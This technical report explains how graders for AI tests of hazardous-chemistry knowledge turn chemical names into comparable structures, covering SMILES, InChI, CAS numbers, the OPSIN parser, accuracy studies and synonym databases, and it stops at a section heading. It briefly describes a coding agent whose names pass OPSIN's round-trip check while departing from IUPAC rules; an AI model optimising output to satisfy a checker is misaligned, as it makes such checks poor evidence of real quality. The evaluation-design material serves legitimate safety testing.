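# Converting chemical names to structures when grading hazardous chemistry answers

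## Why a grader needs structures, and what kinds of chemical name it meets

Name-to-structure conversion means working out from a chemical's name which atoms the molecule contains and how they are connected, in a form a computer can compare. Programmers have worked on it since 1962, when Eugene Garfield wrote software that split simple names into parts and calculated a molecular formula from them (Lowe, *Extraction of chemical structures and reactions from the literature*, 2012). For a long time the people who needed it were mostly chemists searching patents and journals.

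Converting chemical names to structures has gained another use in tests of AI models. To test a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry, evaluators ask it questions, and it replies in ordinary prose. A program called a grader, which may be plain code or include a language model, then scores the reply. When the right answer is a chemical, the grader must recognise it under whatever name the model used.

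"Aspirin" and "2-acetoxybenzoic acid" are names for the same molecule, so a model that gives the second when the reference answer is the first is correct, even though the names share no words. The US drug regulator's page for the substance, FDA's *ASPIRIN*, has more than sixty entries, including "acidum acetylsalicylicum", "ASA" and "BAY1019036". Tidying the text helps only with small differences. Baskaran, Chirsir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reporting Chemical Data in the Environmental Sciences* that an exact text match requires identical names, and names for the same chemical can differ in hyphens, spaces, the order of their parts and spelling (the pesticide endosulfan is also spelled endosulphan). Looser matching can accept the wrong chemical, because the names of two different chemicals may differ by a single letter. For example, the liver converts ethanol, the alcohol in drinks,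 into ethanal. A rule that allows one wrong letter would accept ethanal for ethanol and still reject "2-acetoxybenzoic acid" for aspirin.

### From an answer to a grade

The way out is to compare molecules instead of words. A grader that works like this goes through five steps:

1. It takes the chemical's name out of the answer.
2. It converts the name into a structure.
3. It normalises the structure, removing differences that should not count.
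4. It compares the result with a reference answer or with a list.
5. It turns the outcome of the comparison into a grade.

In this report, a structure is a record of a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. *Molecular representations in AI-driven drug discovery* (David, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A formula alone doesn't identify a molecule, since alanine, sarcosine and lactamide are all C3H7NO2.

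The comparison in step 4 does one of two jobs. One is to check equality, meaning whether the answer and the reference give the same chemical. Developers already test naming programs this way. *NISPO* (2026), an open-source tool that writes names for given structures, runs each name through OPSIN, a parser for systematic names, and passes the name if the resulting structure matches the original; elegant wording is secondary. *SpecMol* (2025) scores its own model's names similarly, by converting them to structures and comparing those.

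The other job is to check whether a chemical is on a control list, an official list of chemicals that a law or treaty regulates. *ChemCrow* (2023), an early chemistry agent built on a language model, has a tool that looks up a molecule's registry number in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and in the Australia Group's export list of weapons precursors. The agent stops work if the tool finds a match. Other control lists cover drugs or industrial chemicals. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024) drew the hazardous chemicals for its questions from several lists, including the US Controlled Substances Act and the European Union's REACH restrictions.

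A membership check is harder than an equality check, where the evaluator knows the reference in advance and can verify its structure by hand once. In a membership check, the answer may contain any chemical, and some entries on the list are family entries, which cover every chemical built on a stated pattern and so have no single structure to compare with.

An evaluator can skip the conversion by making the model answer in a machine-readable notation, as *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does for part of its benchmark of 203 chemistry questions. When the answer is a molecule, the model must write it in SMILES, which represents atoms and bonds as a line of text. The grader uses RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, to convert the model's string and the reference string to a standard form, and requires an exact match. A language model marks the prose answers, checking for essential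 terms from the reference and giving full, partial or no credit.

That design works well for a chemistry exam but less well for a hazard test. Hu and colleagues also gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, single-step questions on naming. Accuracy ranged from 44.5% to 78.8% for converting common names to systematic names, but only from 29.4% to 56.6% for converting common names to SMILES. Newer models presumably do better, but a test that requires SMILES still fails any model that knows the right chemical and writes its SMILES incorrectly, even though someone planning harm would need only the name.

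Another shortcut is to show a language model the name and the reference structure and ask whether they match. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*, tested this on approved drugs with open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. When they paired the SMILES of one drug with the name of a structurally similar one, the models rejected only 17.5% to 43.1% of the false pairs. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform as a judge. They are still a good reason to convert the name to a structure wherever possible and compare the two structures computationally.

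### Writing a structure down

SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System) is the notation that people read most easily. The aspirin record in a European database of small molecules, ChEBI's *acetylsalicylic acid*, has this string:

`CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`

Each letter is an atom, and hydrogen atoms are implied. The string starts with two carbons. The brackets hold a side branch, here an oxygen on a double bond. Another oxygen is bonded to a ring of six carbons, written in lower case because the ring is aromatic. The two 1s mark the atoms where the ring closes. The last part, `C(=O)O`, is the acid group.

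The same molecule gets a different SMILES string if the software starts from a different atom or draws the ring differently. For aspirin, the US drug-research centre NCATS has `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(O)=O`, and PubChemLite has `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`. David and colleagues call SMILES unambiguous but not unique, because each string describes only one compound but a compound has many strings. Software can choose a single "canonical" string for each compound, but toolkits choose it differently, so a grader has to run both of the structures it compares through the same toolkit.

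The International Chemical Identifier, or InChI, removes that difficulty. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which also sets the rules for naming chemicals, developed it with the US standards institute NIST, and one public algorithm computes it. All three databases agree on aspirin's, shown here with its long middle layer cut short:

`InChI=1S/C9H8O4/c1-6(10)13-8-…/h2-5H,1H3,(H,11,12)`

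Slashes divide the InChI into layers. The version mark `1S` comes first, where S stands for the standard settings, followed by the formula, the connections between numbered atoms (`/c`) and the positions of the hydrogens (`/h`). Further layers hold charge, isotopes and stereochemistry (the arrangement of atoms in space) when a molecule needs them. The final bracket assigns one hydrogen jointly to atoms 11 and 12, the two oxygens of the acid group, so the InChI is the same whichever oxygen a chemist draws it on.

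InChIs of large molecules are long, and programs sometimes cut them short. The InChIKey is a fixed-length substitute of 27 characters, which for aspirin is `BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ-UHFFFAOYSA-N`. *InChI, the IUPAC International Chemical Identifier* (Heller, McNaught and colleagues, 2015) explains how the software makes it. A hash function, which scrambles text of any length into a short code, runs over the formula, connections and hydrogens to give the first block of letters. It runs again over most of the remaining layers to give the second block, and the last letter records added or missing protons. Two molecules can in principle share a key, but *InChI version 1.06* puts the chance of even one such collision in a database the size of PubChem, the large public collection, at slightly above 0.01%. That risk is acceptable for grading. A more important limit is that the hash can't be reversed, so a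 grader can get a structure from an InChIKey only by looking it up in a table that already contains it.

The Chemical Abstracts Service (CAS), part of the American Chemical Society, gives each substance a Registry Number in sequence as it enters the registry. Aspirin's is 50-78-2. The number "has no chemical significance", according to the CAS question page. It has up to ten digits in three groups, and the last is a check digit. This matches the final digit of a sum in which the other digits, from right to left, are multiplied by 1, 2, 3 and so on. For aspirin, the sum is 8 + 14 + 0 + 20 = 42, so the check digit is 2. The check catches most typing errors, but not a valid number that belongs to another chemical. Baskaran and colleagues warn that spreadsheets can also corrupt the numbers. Excel can read 75-09-2, the number of the solvent dichloromethane, as 2 September 1975. Numbers can also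 go out of use. The insecticide DDT has a current number and a deleted one, and both still appear in databases and publications.

The sodium salt of aspirin shows why step 3, normalising, is needed. The salt is aspirin that has lost a proton and gained a sodium ion. Its InChIKey on the NCATS record is `JZLOKWGVGHYBKD-UHFFFAOYSA-M`, and the first block differs completely from aspirin's, so a grader that compared the raw keys would treat the two as unrelated chemicals. Whether the grader should accept the salt depends on the question, but few examiners would want to reject it by accident. The usual solution is to remove such ions and neutralise what is left before computing the key. The compound-library workflow in *From library to landscape* removes sodium, chlorine and acetate but keeps lithium and antimony, because it drops only ions with no physiological relevance in the test solution.

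How to treat salts is one setting among several. *Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (Akhondi, Muresan and colleagues, 2015) uses a scheme with five: ignore small fragments, ignore isotopes, ignore charges, treat tautomers (forms that differ in where a hydrogen sits) as one, and ignore stereochemistry. Some of this happens even if the evaluator doesn't choose it. For example, the standard InChI is the same for all five tautomers of the weedkiller atrazine. Every setting widens what counts as the same chemical. This can matter particularly for stereochemistry, because two mirror-image forms of a drug may act quite differently in the body.

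### The kinds of name

Chemists sort names first by how much of the structure they spell out. A systematic name consists wholly of specially coined or selected syllables (IUPAC Gold Book, *systematic name*, 2025). A semi-systematic name has at least one part with a systematic sense (IUPAC Gold Book, *semisystematic name*, 2014), and a trivial name has none (IUPAC Gold Book, *trivial name*, 2025). Lowe gives all three kinds of name for caffeine. A chemist can draw the molecule from the systematic name, 1,3,7-trimethyl-1H-purine-2,6(3H,7H)-dione. The semi-systematic name, 1,3,7-trimethylxanthine, places three methyl groups on xanthine, so the reader must already know xanthine's structure. The trivial name, "caffeine", can be converted to a structure only by looking it up in a dictionary.

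Medicine and commerce add further kinds of name. Aspirin has examples of them all.

| Kind of name | Example for aspirin | What it reveals about the structure |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic name | 2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid | All of it, to a reader who knows the rules |
| Semi-systematic name | acetylsalicylic acid | An acetyl group, attached to something the reader must look up |
| Trivial name | aspirin | Almost nothing |
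| Generic name | acidum acetylsalicylicum | Varies; many contain a stem that shows the drug family, such as -cillin |
| Brand name | Easprin, Durlaza | Nothing |
| Research code | BAY1019036, NSC-27223 | Nothing; the letters hint at who issued it |
| Registry number | 50-78-2 | Nothing |
| Class name | salicylates, benzoic acids | A part that many different molecules share |

These categories of name overlap. "Acetylsalicylic acid" is a semi-systematic name and also the official generic name in much of the world. "Aspirin" began as a Bayer brand name, and Bayer still holds the trade mark in some countries. Even systematic names contain trivial parts. Lowe notes that the rules retain "purine", and that "methane" and "ethane" are also trivial, strictly speaking, since neither begins with a syllable that counts the carbons. The regular forms would be "monane" and "diane". A program that reads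 systematic names therefore needs a vocabulary of trivial names as well as a grammar.

A brand name can also stand for a mixture. The FDA page has dozens of entries like "Excedrin component aspirin", because Excedrin tablets contain other active ingredients. A grader that resolves "Excedrin" to aspirin alone loses part of the answer. If a model instead gives a class name, such as "a salicylate" for aspirin, the answer is true but doesn't identify the compound, and no converter can produce a single structure for it.

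How a converter has to work depends on whether a name is systematic or non-systematic, a distinction Akhondi and colleagues draw for chemical identifiers. An algorithm or a set of rules derives systematic identifiers, such as systematic names, SMILES and InChI, from the structure. Non-systematic identifiers, such as brand names, generic names, research codes and CAS numbers, are assigned by people, so only a record links them to the molecule. For the antibiotic ampicillin, the non-systematic identifiers the team collected included "penbritin", "ay-6108", "AMP" and "DB00415", which is another database's record number entered in a field meant for names.

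Software can check a derived identifier by computing the InChI from the structure, or by converting the systematic name back to a structure, and comparing the result with the record. An assigned identifier such as "penbritin" can't be computed from a structure, so only a person with the right sources can tell whether it belongs to the structure beside it. Akhondi and colleagues observe that a program can still look for ambiguity, meaning one name attached to more than one structure.

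Anyone can derive a name for a molecule that has not yet been made, but an assigned name requires an authority to have recorded the substance. Heller and colleagues add that even the largest registry cannot hold every known chemical, and that some registries charge for access. CAS has more than 300 million substances in its registry and offers nearly 500,000 of them in a free public collection.

A converter can parse a name that was derived from the structure, but it has to look up a name that somebody assigned. Semi-systematic names need both parsing and lookup. The remaining option is to ask a language model, which will attempt any kind of name.

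### What a converter can return

A converter can return the right structure, a wrong structure, several structures or nothing. Returning several structures is correct for an ambiguous name such as "xylene", which fits three different molecules. Returning nothing is an abstention if the converter reports it openly. Chalk's *OPSIN* describes how the OPSIN website shows an error with the part of the name it could not interpret, which often helps the user find a misspelling. A grader can also abstain by reporting that it could not settle on a result, and a list of several candidates is usually a reason to do so.

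Some wrong structures are further from correct than others. When Lowe tested converters in 2012, he separated results with wrongly joined atoms from those with the right connections but the wrong spatial arrangement. The commercial program Marvin, in its version at the time, read "(S)-bromo(chloro)fluoromethane" correctly except that it lost the (S), which specifies which of two mirror images the name means. That error would lead a grader to mark the answer wrong if it compares stereochemistry, but would have no effect if it ignores stereochemistry.

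A converter's precision is the share of its returned structures that are right, and its recall is the share of all the names that it gets right. Suppose two converters are each given 100 names. Converter A gets 90 right and 4 wrong and abstains on 6, so its precision is 95.7% (90 out of 94) and its recall is 90%. Converter B always answers, and gets 93 right and 7 wrong, so its precision and recall are both 93%. B has the higher recall, but A's abstentions are visible, so the evaluator can pass those six names to another converter or to a chemist. If all six are then converted correctly, A ends with 96 right and 4 wrong, while B still has seven errors and no sign of which names they are.

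Published figures need checking because both measures depend on knowing the correct structures. Lowe also ran converters on 248,846 names from US patents. He had no answer key for these, so he could only count how many names yielded any structure, and he called that recall as well. A converter could score perfectly on this count even if every structure it produced was wrong.

A wrong structure tends to do more harm than no structure, because it looks like any other result. Lowe describes an older open-source converter, ChemNomParse, that systematically misplaced the endings of names. Given 3-chloropropanamide, it put the amide group at the wrong end of the chain. The output was still a structure, so the later steps of a grader would have processed it without an error. In an equality check, a structure like that almost never matches the reference, so the model loses credit for a correct answer.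 In a membership check, a wrong conversion of a listed chemical's name will nearly always produce an unlisted chemical, because the listed ones are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions on record, unless the mistake is slight enough to stay within a family entry. In both cases, the evaluation most likely understates how much dangerous chemistry the model knows, and the evaluator has no particular reason to check.

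This is why Lowe, when extending OPSIN, required any newly supported kind of name to produce either the intended structure or none. The rule prevents grading errors only if the grader treats a missing structure differently from a wrong one. Otherwise, the grader may compare an empty result with the reference and mark the answer wrong because they differ.

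## How a rule-based parser reads a systematic name

A systematic name specifies a molecule's skeleton, the groups attached to it, and their positions, which are given by numbers called locants. A rule-based parser splits the name into these parts, checks that they come in an order the naming rules allow, and builds the molecule. It can therefore read a name that nobody has recorded. For example, OPSIN, the Open Parser for Systematic IUPAC Nomenclature, reads "dodectetractkiliane" as an unbranched chain of 1,412 carbon atoms by adding 2, 10, 400 and 1,000.

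### From formulas to structures

Garfield's 1962 program produced only a molecular formula. It treated "prop" as three carbon atoms and "ene" as a double bond, then calculated the number of hydrogens, giving C3H6 for propene. In 1967 and 1974, CAS published accounts of an in-house program that built whole structures. CAS wanted to check that the names in its registry were valid and matched the structures listed with them. The program processed each name from left to right without a formal grammar (a written set of rules for which parts may follow which).

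Kirby and colleagues at the University of Hull wrote such a grammar in the 1980s. It was context-free, so it could track brackets nested to any depth. They noticed that, apart from brackets, much of chemical nomenclature also fits a regular grammar, which is simpler and faster to run but can't track unlimited nesting.

OPSIN uses a regular grammar. OPSIN began at the University of Cambridge as part of a program for mining chemistry papers, and Lowe rewrote nearly all of it from 2008 onwards. The details below describe version 1.2.0, from December 2011, which he documents in his thesis. Later versions cover more names, but the documentation of OPSIN 2.8.0 still refers readers to a 2011 paper by Lowe and others for how the program works.

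### Splitting the name

OPSIN first standardizes the characters. The Greek letter lambda may be written as "λ", ".lambda." or "$l", and OPSIN converts all three to "lambda". It changes British "sulphuric" to "sulfuric", so its vocabulary needs only one spelling. It also reorders the inverted names that CAS uses in its indexes, so "benzene, ethyl-" becomes "ethylbenzene".

The next step is harder, because chemical names seldom mark where one part stops and the next starts. The 2008 version of OPSIN listed every way of cutting a name into pieces from its vocabulary and sorted out the nonsense afterwards. For propan-2-ol, the alcohol in many hand sanitisers, there are two ways:

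- `prop` + `an` + `-` + `2-` + `ol`
- `propa` + `n-` + `2-` + `ol`

The second candidate is wrong, although every piece in it is a real name fragment. Its "n-" is the prefix that means a straight chain, as in "n-butane". Two candidates are easy to handle, but a long name with ten places that can each be read two ways has 1,024.

Lowe's version splits the name into pieces and parses it at the same time. Each piece of vocabulary belongs to one or more of 123 classes, such as multipliers ("di", "tetra") or suffixes. The grammar defines which sequences of classes are legal, using a single regular expression (a pattern for matching text) 251,224 characters long. A software library compiles this into a finite-state automaton, a network of states with a fixed list of permitted moves out of each. OPSIN starts in the first state and looks only for pieces whose class the grammar permits there. Whenever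 it finds one, it moves to the next state and repeats the search on the rest of the name.

Propan-2-ol goes through the automaton like this:

1. Both "prop" and "propa" match the start of the name, so OPSIN follows both.
2. After "propa", the grammar permits nothing that matches "n-2-ol". This path ends.
3. After "prop" comes "an", which means that the chain has only single bonds. The word could stop here, because OPSIN treats the final "e" of "propane" as optional. But a word may stop only at a space or at the end of the name, and the next character is a hyphen, so this path ends too.
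4. The remaining path continues through the hyphen and "2-" to "ol". It uses up the whole name and finishes in a state that the grammar accepts.

Only one parse remains, as with most names. When several remain, OPSIN applies later rules to choose one. For example, "tetradecyl" could mean one chain of fourteen carbons or four chains of ten. OPSIN reads it as the single chain unless four locants precede it, because IUPAC's form for four separate chains is "tetrakis(decyl)". "Thiophenol" can be split as `thio` + `phenol` or as `thiophen` + `ol`, which are different molecules, and OPSIN uses the first unless a locant precedes the "ol".

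Brackets need a separate pass, since a regular grammar can't check that each opening bracket has a matching closing one. OPSIN pairs the brackets after parsing and rejects the parse if any are unmatched.

### Building the molecule

OPSIN turns the surviving parse into an XML tree, a nested record with an entry for each meaningful piece of the name. The entry for "pyridin" contains the structure of pyridine, and the entry for "tetra" contains the number 4. OPSIN then turns the skeletons into small molecular fragments and applies the other pieces to them. For propan-2-ol, it makes a chain of three carbons, numbers them, and attaches the oxygen represented by "ol" to carbon 2. Hydrogens fill the unused bonds. The result in SMILES is `CC(O)C`.

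Names of more than one word need a further rule for how the words relate. In "ethyl ethanoate", "ethyl" names a fragment and "ethanoate" names an ion that can stand alone. OPSIN recognises the name as an ester, joins the ethyl group to the charged oxygen of the ethanoate, and removes the charge. Spaces don't reliably separate what OPSIN counts as words. It treats "acetic acid" as one word and "acetic anhydride" as two, because "anhydride" is an instruction to change the molecule.

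Caffeine is a slightly harder case. EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute, uses it to illustrate OPSIN under the name 1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione, which has these parts:

| Part of the name | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 1,3,7- | Use positions 1, 3 and 7 |
| tri | Attach three copies |
| methyl | A group of one carbon and its hydrogens |
| purine | Skeleton of two joined rings, with nine numbered atoms |
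| 2,6- | Use positions 2 and 6 |
| di | Attach two copies |
| one | An oxygen on a double bond |

The oxygens go on carbons 2 and 6, and the methyl groups on nitrogens 1, 3 and 7. OPSIN must then decide where the double bonds inside the rings go, which the name doesn't spell out. When it first loads a ring like purine, it leaves these bonds open and flags the atoms that could take part in one. Carbons 2 and 6 now have all four of their bonds in use, and nitrogens 1, 3 and 7 have all three, so these atoms lose their flags. Atoms 4, 5, 8 and 9 keep theirs. OPSIN begins with atoms that have only one possible partner. Atom 8 can pair only with 9, and atom 5 only with 4. That settles both double bonds, and the molecule is caffeine:

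`CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C)C(=O)N2C`

OPSIN can still reject the name. It counts the bonds on each atom and rejects any structure in which an atom has more than it can stably form. Some names contain the same information twice. Bicyclo[2.2.2]octane has two shared atoms connected by three bridges of two atoms each, which makes eight, and "oct" also means eight. If a typing error changes one of the digits, the two counts differ and OPSIN can reject the name instead of building the wrong molecule. For salts, it balances the electrical charges. The name "iron(3+) sulfate" omits the number of each ion, but only a ratio of two irons to three sulfates is neutral.

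OPSIN handles stereochemistry last. One form of lactic acid is (2R)-2-hydroxypropanoic acid, where R specifies one of two mirror-image arrangements around carbon 2. To apply the R, OPSIN has to rank the four neighbours attached to that carbon by a standard procedure, which ranks higher atomic numbers first. Oxygen comes first and hydrogen last, but the other two neighbours are both carbon, so the procedure compares the atoms attached to them. The acid carbon has oxygens attached and the methyl carbon has only hydrogens, so the acid carbon ranks higher. The ranking and the letter R together determine the arrangement. If OPSIN can't determine which of two neighbours ranks higher, it reports a failure.

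The output is SMILES, InChI or a markup format that also records the position numbers. The status returned with the structure also matters to a grader, because version 2.8.0 of OPSIN gives a warning if it has built a structure but the name seemed ambiguous or it ignored some of the stereochemistry. By default, it ignores only optical rotation, the direction in which a substance turns polarised light, because no algorithm can work out the arrangement of atoms from that. If OPSIN fails, it can parse the name again from right to left to find the fault. Lowe's example is the invented name "1,3-dimethyl-4-unknownyl-benzene". Reading from the left stops after "4-" and reading from the right stops at "yl", so "unknown" must be missing from the vocabulary.

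### A more lenient parser

Name=Struct, the commercial converter inside the drawing program ChemBioDraw, has a looser design. According to Lowe, it takes the longest piece it recognises at each point, with special rules to prevent wrong splits, and accepts any punctuation mark as a separator. A piece can have several meanings, ranked by preference, and the program chooses between them based on the neighbouring pieces. It is designed to read names with small mistakes, and even names that follow no official system.

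Brecher (2002), then director of software development at CambridgeSoft, the maker of Name=Struct, explained the reason for such leniency in *From chemical name to structure*. People can name the same compound in many legitimate ways. The first half of "copper sulfate" can be "copper", "cupric", "copper(II)" or "copper(2+)", and the second half has two spellings, which already makes eight names. But a converter can't ignore small differences. "Methyl ethyl malonate", "methylethyl malonate", "methyl ethylmalonate" and "methylethylmalonate" differ only in their spaces but describe four different structures. Brecher advised interpreting a name literally first, and more flexibly only if that fails. "Benzyne", for example, is a chemical in its own right, though it may look like a misspelling of "benzene".

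Brecher stated that Name=Struct could produce structures for 70–90% of the names in most real-life lists, and that more than 99% of these structures were accurate. He didn't name a test set, so the figures are best read as a developer's estimate. Lowe thought a lenient converter might cope better with the wide variety of names in real use but produce more wrong structures when a name is odd.

That drawback matters more for a grader than for a chemist searching patents, who will look at the result. OPSIN isn't fully strict either. It accepts "ethylalcohol" without the space, and it guesses at some names that leave out brackets or positions. Still, it makes sense to try the stricter parser first and pass only the names it can't read to a more lenient one. The evaluator then knows which structures depend on a lenient reading.

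### Accuracy on computed and published names

Lowe's main test in 2012 used 30,000 random compounds from PubChem. Four commercial programs each generated names for between 29,301 and 29,961 of them. Lowe converted the names back to structures with OPSIN 1.2.0 and two competitors, ChemBioDraw 12 and Marvin 5.8.2, and compared the InChI of each result with that of the original compound. OPSIN's recall was between 96.2% and 99.0%, depending on which program had generated the names, and its precision was between 97.9% and 99.3%.

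Problems with the names probably caused part of the shortfall. When OPSIN failed on a name from the program ACD/Name, at least one of the other two converters got it right in only 4.1% of cases. ACD/Name omitted the D or L that specifies the mirror-image form of an amino acid, and all three converters assumed L. For names from ChemBioDraw, the figure was 45.5%, but one of the other two converters was reading names generated by its own software. In an earlier published test, after Lowe and his co-authors removed incorrect and ambiguous names by hand, an older version of OPSIN had a precision above 99.8%.

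For the 248,846 patent names, Lowe could count only whether a converter produced any structure. OPSIN produced structures for 2–10% more names than its competitors did when they read the names as printed. Much of ChemBioDraw's deficit came from characters it couldn't read, such as Greek letters and prime marks. After Lowe ran the names through OPSIN's tidying step, ChemBioDraw produced structures for slightly more names than OPSIN. At least a tenth of the names were probably not chemical names or didn't contain enough information to build a structure.

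Lowe measured precision on computer-generated names because their correct structures are known in advance, but results on such names overstate how well a parser handles names written by people. He cites a study by Eller, who found 26% of the names in a sample from the published literature formally unacceptable, compared with about 1% of the names that three naming programs produced. Software doesn't mistype, and it applies the rules consistently. *Communication and re-use of chemical information in bioscience* (2005) calls it a common error to assume that a grammar can parse any chemical name, because authors often take shortcuts, mistype or mix in trivial fragments.

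Merkys, Vaitkus and colleagues (2023), in *Graph isomorphism-based algorithm for cross-checking chemical and crystallographic descriptions*, ran OPSIN 2.4.0 on 128,600 names that scientists had written themselves, taken from files in the Crystallography Open Database. They first corrected some common errors, such as "napthalen" for "naphthalen". OPSIN converted about 46,000 of the names, or 36%. The test was harsh because the database contains many minerals and metal compounds, which OPSIN was not built for, and because some of the names came from the titles of papers. Careless writing also caused some failures, since nearly 2,500 of the names had unbalanced brackets.

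Merkys and colleagues also compared more than 34,500 of OPSIN's structures with hand-curated ones. Roughly 2,300 pairs, or 7%, differed in ways that the software couldn't account for. An earlier, looser comparison had found 1,167 mismatches in just over 30,000 pairs. Not all of these mismatches are OPSIN's errors, because the name or the curated structure may be wrong. When the team manually examined just over 30 mismatches from all their comparisons, about 20 needed correction in the database.

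OPSIN certainly caused one mismatch. Version 2.4.0 put an oxygen atom in the wrong place in a compound that version 2.3.0 had read correctly. An upgrade can change a grade even when the model's answer is the same, so evaluators should record the version they use and rerun saved answers before switching to a new one.

The OPSIN website has moved from Cambridge to EMBL-EBI, where it has more than 14,000 visitors a month. It now runs version 2.9.0 and advises anyone with large numbers of names to install the program locally.

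*NISPO* tested OPSIN 2.9.0 on a much larger set in July 2026, using about 103 million molecules from PubChem. The commercial program Lexichem computes PubChem's systematic names, and OPSIN converted 99.0% of them back to the right structure, which matches the top of Lowe's range from 2012. The remaining 1% is about a million names, and the test doesn't show whether Lexichem or OPSIN was at fault. The selection also made the task easier for both programs, because it included only molecules with at most 50 non-hydrogen atoms, made from ten common elements, and left out salts and isotope labels. In another recent test, *SpecMol* found that OPSIN converted 98% of systematic names correctly, compared with 45% for its own trained model.

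These results support using OPSIN as the first converter for any systematic name of an ordinary organic molecule. They don't measure how well it would do on names from a language model, which learns from both chemists' names and names generated by software, and has no rule engine to keep it consistent. An evaluator can check this with little effort by having a chemist review OPSIN's structures for a sample of real answers.

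### A name can parse without being standard

*NISPO* used the 99.0% figure only as a benchmark. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, wrote all of the naming tool's code over 40 days. Its goal was a tool whose names passed the same round trip through OPSIN, and it could consult OPSIN's source code. The finished tool succeeded for 98.1% of the 103 million molecules.

Some of the agent's names are strange. Its early versions wrote names averaging 98 characters, compared with 81 for PubChem's, so the developers added short names as a second goal. The agent then began to use "boc" and "triflyloxy", laboratory abbreviations that OPSIN accepts but IUPAC doesn't. It called one molecule an "alpha-oxotryptamin", without the final "e", where a chemist would more likely have named it as a form of indole-3-acetamide. It also wrote a simple carbon chain as a long series of nested "methyl" groups,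 when "butane-1,4-diyl" would have been enough.

OPSIN converts all of these names to the right molecules. A successful parse therefore shows that OPSIN can derive a structure from a name, but it is little evidence that the name follows the official recommendations. This leniency suits a hazard test, because a model that gives a chemical a clumsy name has still identified it. It would be a flaw in a nomenclature exam, where "alpha-oxotryptamin" would receive full marks.

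Comparing names as text would be a poor remedy even in that exam. *Translating the InChI* (2021) compared the names that commercial programs gave to 100 molecules and found that almost none agreed, often because the programs use brackets differently. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* argues that requiring the exact PubChem name is too strict, since a molecule can have several valid IUPAC names.

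The round-trip test measures only whether the program that writes a name and the program that reads it agree. If both apply a rule incorrectly in the same way, the molecule comes back unchanged and the incorrect name passes. This is more likely with a tool like *NISPO*, whose developers optimised it against OPSIN, than with Lexichem.

### What OPSIN still can't read

Lowe ended his account in 2012 with a list of gaps. The documentation for version 2.8.0 and the website for 2.9.0 show that later releases have closed some of them.

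| Area | Version 1.2.0 (2011) | Versions 2.8.0 and 2.9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sugars | Mainly simple names ending in "-ose" | Also glycosides, including chains of linked sugars |
| Prefixes that remove a group | "deoxy" only | Also "anhydro", "demethyl", "deamino" and "dehydro" |
| Inorganic compounds | Mostly unsupported, apart from simple salts | "Basic" support, such as mercury(II) chloride |
| Stereochemistry | No "endo", "exo", "syn" or "anti" | Less common terms still unsupported |
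| Natural products | Most alkaloids and terpenoids missing | Most still missing |
| Ambiguous names | No general detection | A warning when a name appears ambiguous |

The gap in natural products is the most likely to affect a grader. Alkaloids are nitrogen compounds, mostly from plants, that include medicines such as quinine and morphine. Chemists often name a modified alkaloid by adding prefixes to the name of the parent. If the parent isn't in the vocabulary, OPSIN can't use the prefixes either, however regular they are. Most drug names are absent too, and Lowe found that unrecognised trivial names were among the main causes of failure on the OPSIN website. Whoever adds a name must also enter the accepted numbering of the atoms, the stereochemistry and the suffixes that the name can take.

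Coordination compounds, such as the cancer drug cisplatin, are harder to parse. In these compounds, whole molecules bind to a metal atom. An attached group in an organic name usually has an ending that marks it as attached, such as the "yl" in "methyl". But in "dichlorodipyridine platinum(II)", the attached pyridine has the same name as the free molecule, so a parser can't tell which is meant until it reaches "platinum".

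Better parsing wouldn't fully solve this, because SMILES has no symbol for the bond between the metal and such a molecule. According to Merkys and colleagues, software either draws it as an ordinary single bond or leaves it out. When they compared curated structures with structures derived from crystal data, nearly 10% of entries had mismatches that the software couldn't account for, and this ambiguity was a major cause. Two converters can therefore both interpret the name of a metal compound correctly and still return different strings. Evaluators should store every accepted form of the reference structure for metal compounds like these, or match them by registry number.

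Chemists also write formulas in place of names. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) tested a chain of automatic converters on 1,724 occurrences of chemical names in papers. The chain resolved 87.5% correctly, gave a wrong structure for 33 (about 2%), and returned nothing for 10.6%. Almost all of the occurrences that returned nothing were shorthand for salts and metal compounds, such as KOtBu for potassium tert-butoxide, and a short table of aliases covered these.

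### When familiar parts make the wrong molecule

A gap in the vocabulary usually leads to an error message, which the grader can act on. A trivial name that happens to consist of parts the parser knows is a worse problem. Lowe's example is methanophenazine, a natural compound in the membranes of certain methane-producing microbes. The "methano" refers to those microbes. The molecule is phenazine, which is three joined rings, with a long side chain attached through an oxygen atom.

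In systematic names, "methano" stands for a bridge of one carbon atom across a ring system, as in "2,3-methanoindene". A parser that doesn't have methanophenazine in its vocabulary can read the name as phenazine with such a bridge. The resulting structure lacks the long side chain and the oxygen. The earlier steps don't prevent this error, because the sequence of parts is legal and every atom can have an acceptable number of bonds.

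OPSIN's developers can fix this by adding the whole name to the vocabulary, where it overrides the reading by parts. Lowe had already handled several similar names, such as xanthic acid, which is unrelated to xanthene, and cysteic acid, which is not the amino acid cysteine. But a developer can add an exception only after somebody has noticed the error. The high scores on computed names offer little reassurance here, because a program that builds names from structures is unlikely to produce "methanophenazine".

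A grader can catch many of these errors by looking up each name in a database as well as parsing it. If the database's structure for "methanophenazine" differs from OPSIN's, the grader should abstain and pass the name to a chemist.

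## Looking names up in synonym databases

A synonym database stores chemical names beside the structures they refer to, so a lookup can return a structure without analysing the name. "Penbritin" is therefore as easy to look up as "ethanol", and looking up "methanophenazine" returns the structure with its side chain intact if somebody has entered it correctly. But unlike a parser, a lookup finds nothing for a compound that nobody has deposited.

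A lookup also fails if the compound is in the database but the name isn't. This affects long systematic names most. PubChem's systematic name for the cholesterol drug Lipitor is 116 characters long, and an answer with one bracket in a different place won't match it. Lookup works best for the short names that people use.

### From a depositor's record to a compound

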